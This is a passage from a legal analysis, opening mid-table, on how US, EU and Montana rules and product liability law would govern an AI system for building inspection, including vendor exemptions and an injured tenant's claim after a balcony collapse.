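| Memorandum M-25-21 | The agency must compare the AI with its inspectors | An official decides whether to accept the risk |
| Product liability | An injured resident must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, with help from presumptions | The AI stays in use, and the vendor may have to pay later |
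| Right to compute | The state must show that a restriction is necessary | The state probably cannot justify a ban |
| Malgieri and Pasquale's licence | The vendor must justify the AI before using or selling it | The city keeps its inspectors |

The vendor might still pass a device-style review. If older inspection software already on sale missed 14% of defects, the vendor could try to show that its AI is equivalent to that software, and nobody would compare it with human inspectors, who miss 10%. The vendor could also seek an exemption by selling the AI as advice to an inspector. An exemption like the one for medical software would not cover a system that analyses photographs, but it could cover one that works from written site reports.

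The AI Act's list of high-risk areas does not mention building inspection, so the table covers the case where the system counts as high-risk for some other reason. Otherwise, the vendor would not even have to make this self-assessment, though national building law could still require a qualified person to approve the house. M-25-21 would apply only if a federal agency used the AI to inspect buildings, such as its own offices. The agency would probably have to treat the AI as high-impact, because the presumption of high impact covers fire and life safety systems within structures.

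Under Montana law, a builder could run the software on his own site, and the state would have to meet a strict test to ban this. But a city that accepts only a human inspector's approval does not stop anyone from using a computer. A court might therefore find that the city has not imposed a restriction it must justify, in which case the builder could still consult the AI but would have no right to make the city act on its opinion.

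Liability law matters most if a balcony collapses. An injured tenant in the EU could ask the court to order the vendor to disclose the photographs and the AI's records. If the vendor refused, the court would presume that the software was defective. If it complied but the records were too complex to interpret, she could try to show that a defect was likely. Missing one rotten beam might not be enough, since human inspectors miss some too, and the vendor could argue that the builder alone caused the collapse. Her case would be easier if the vendor had broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries. The AI Act's high-risk requirements could presumably supply such a rule, but they will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.
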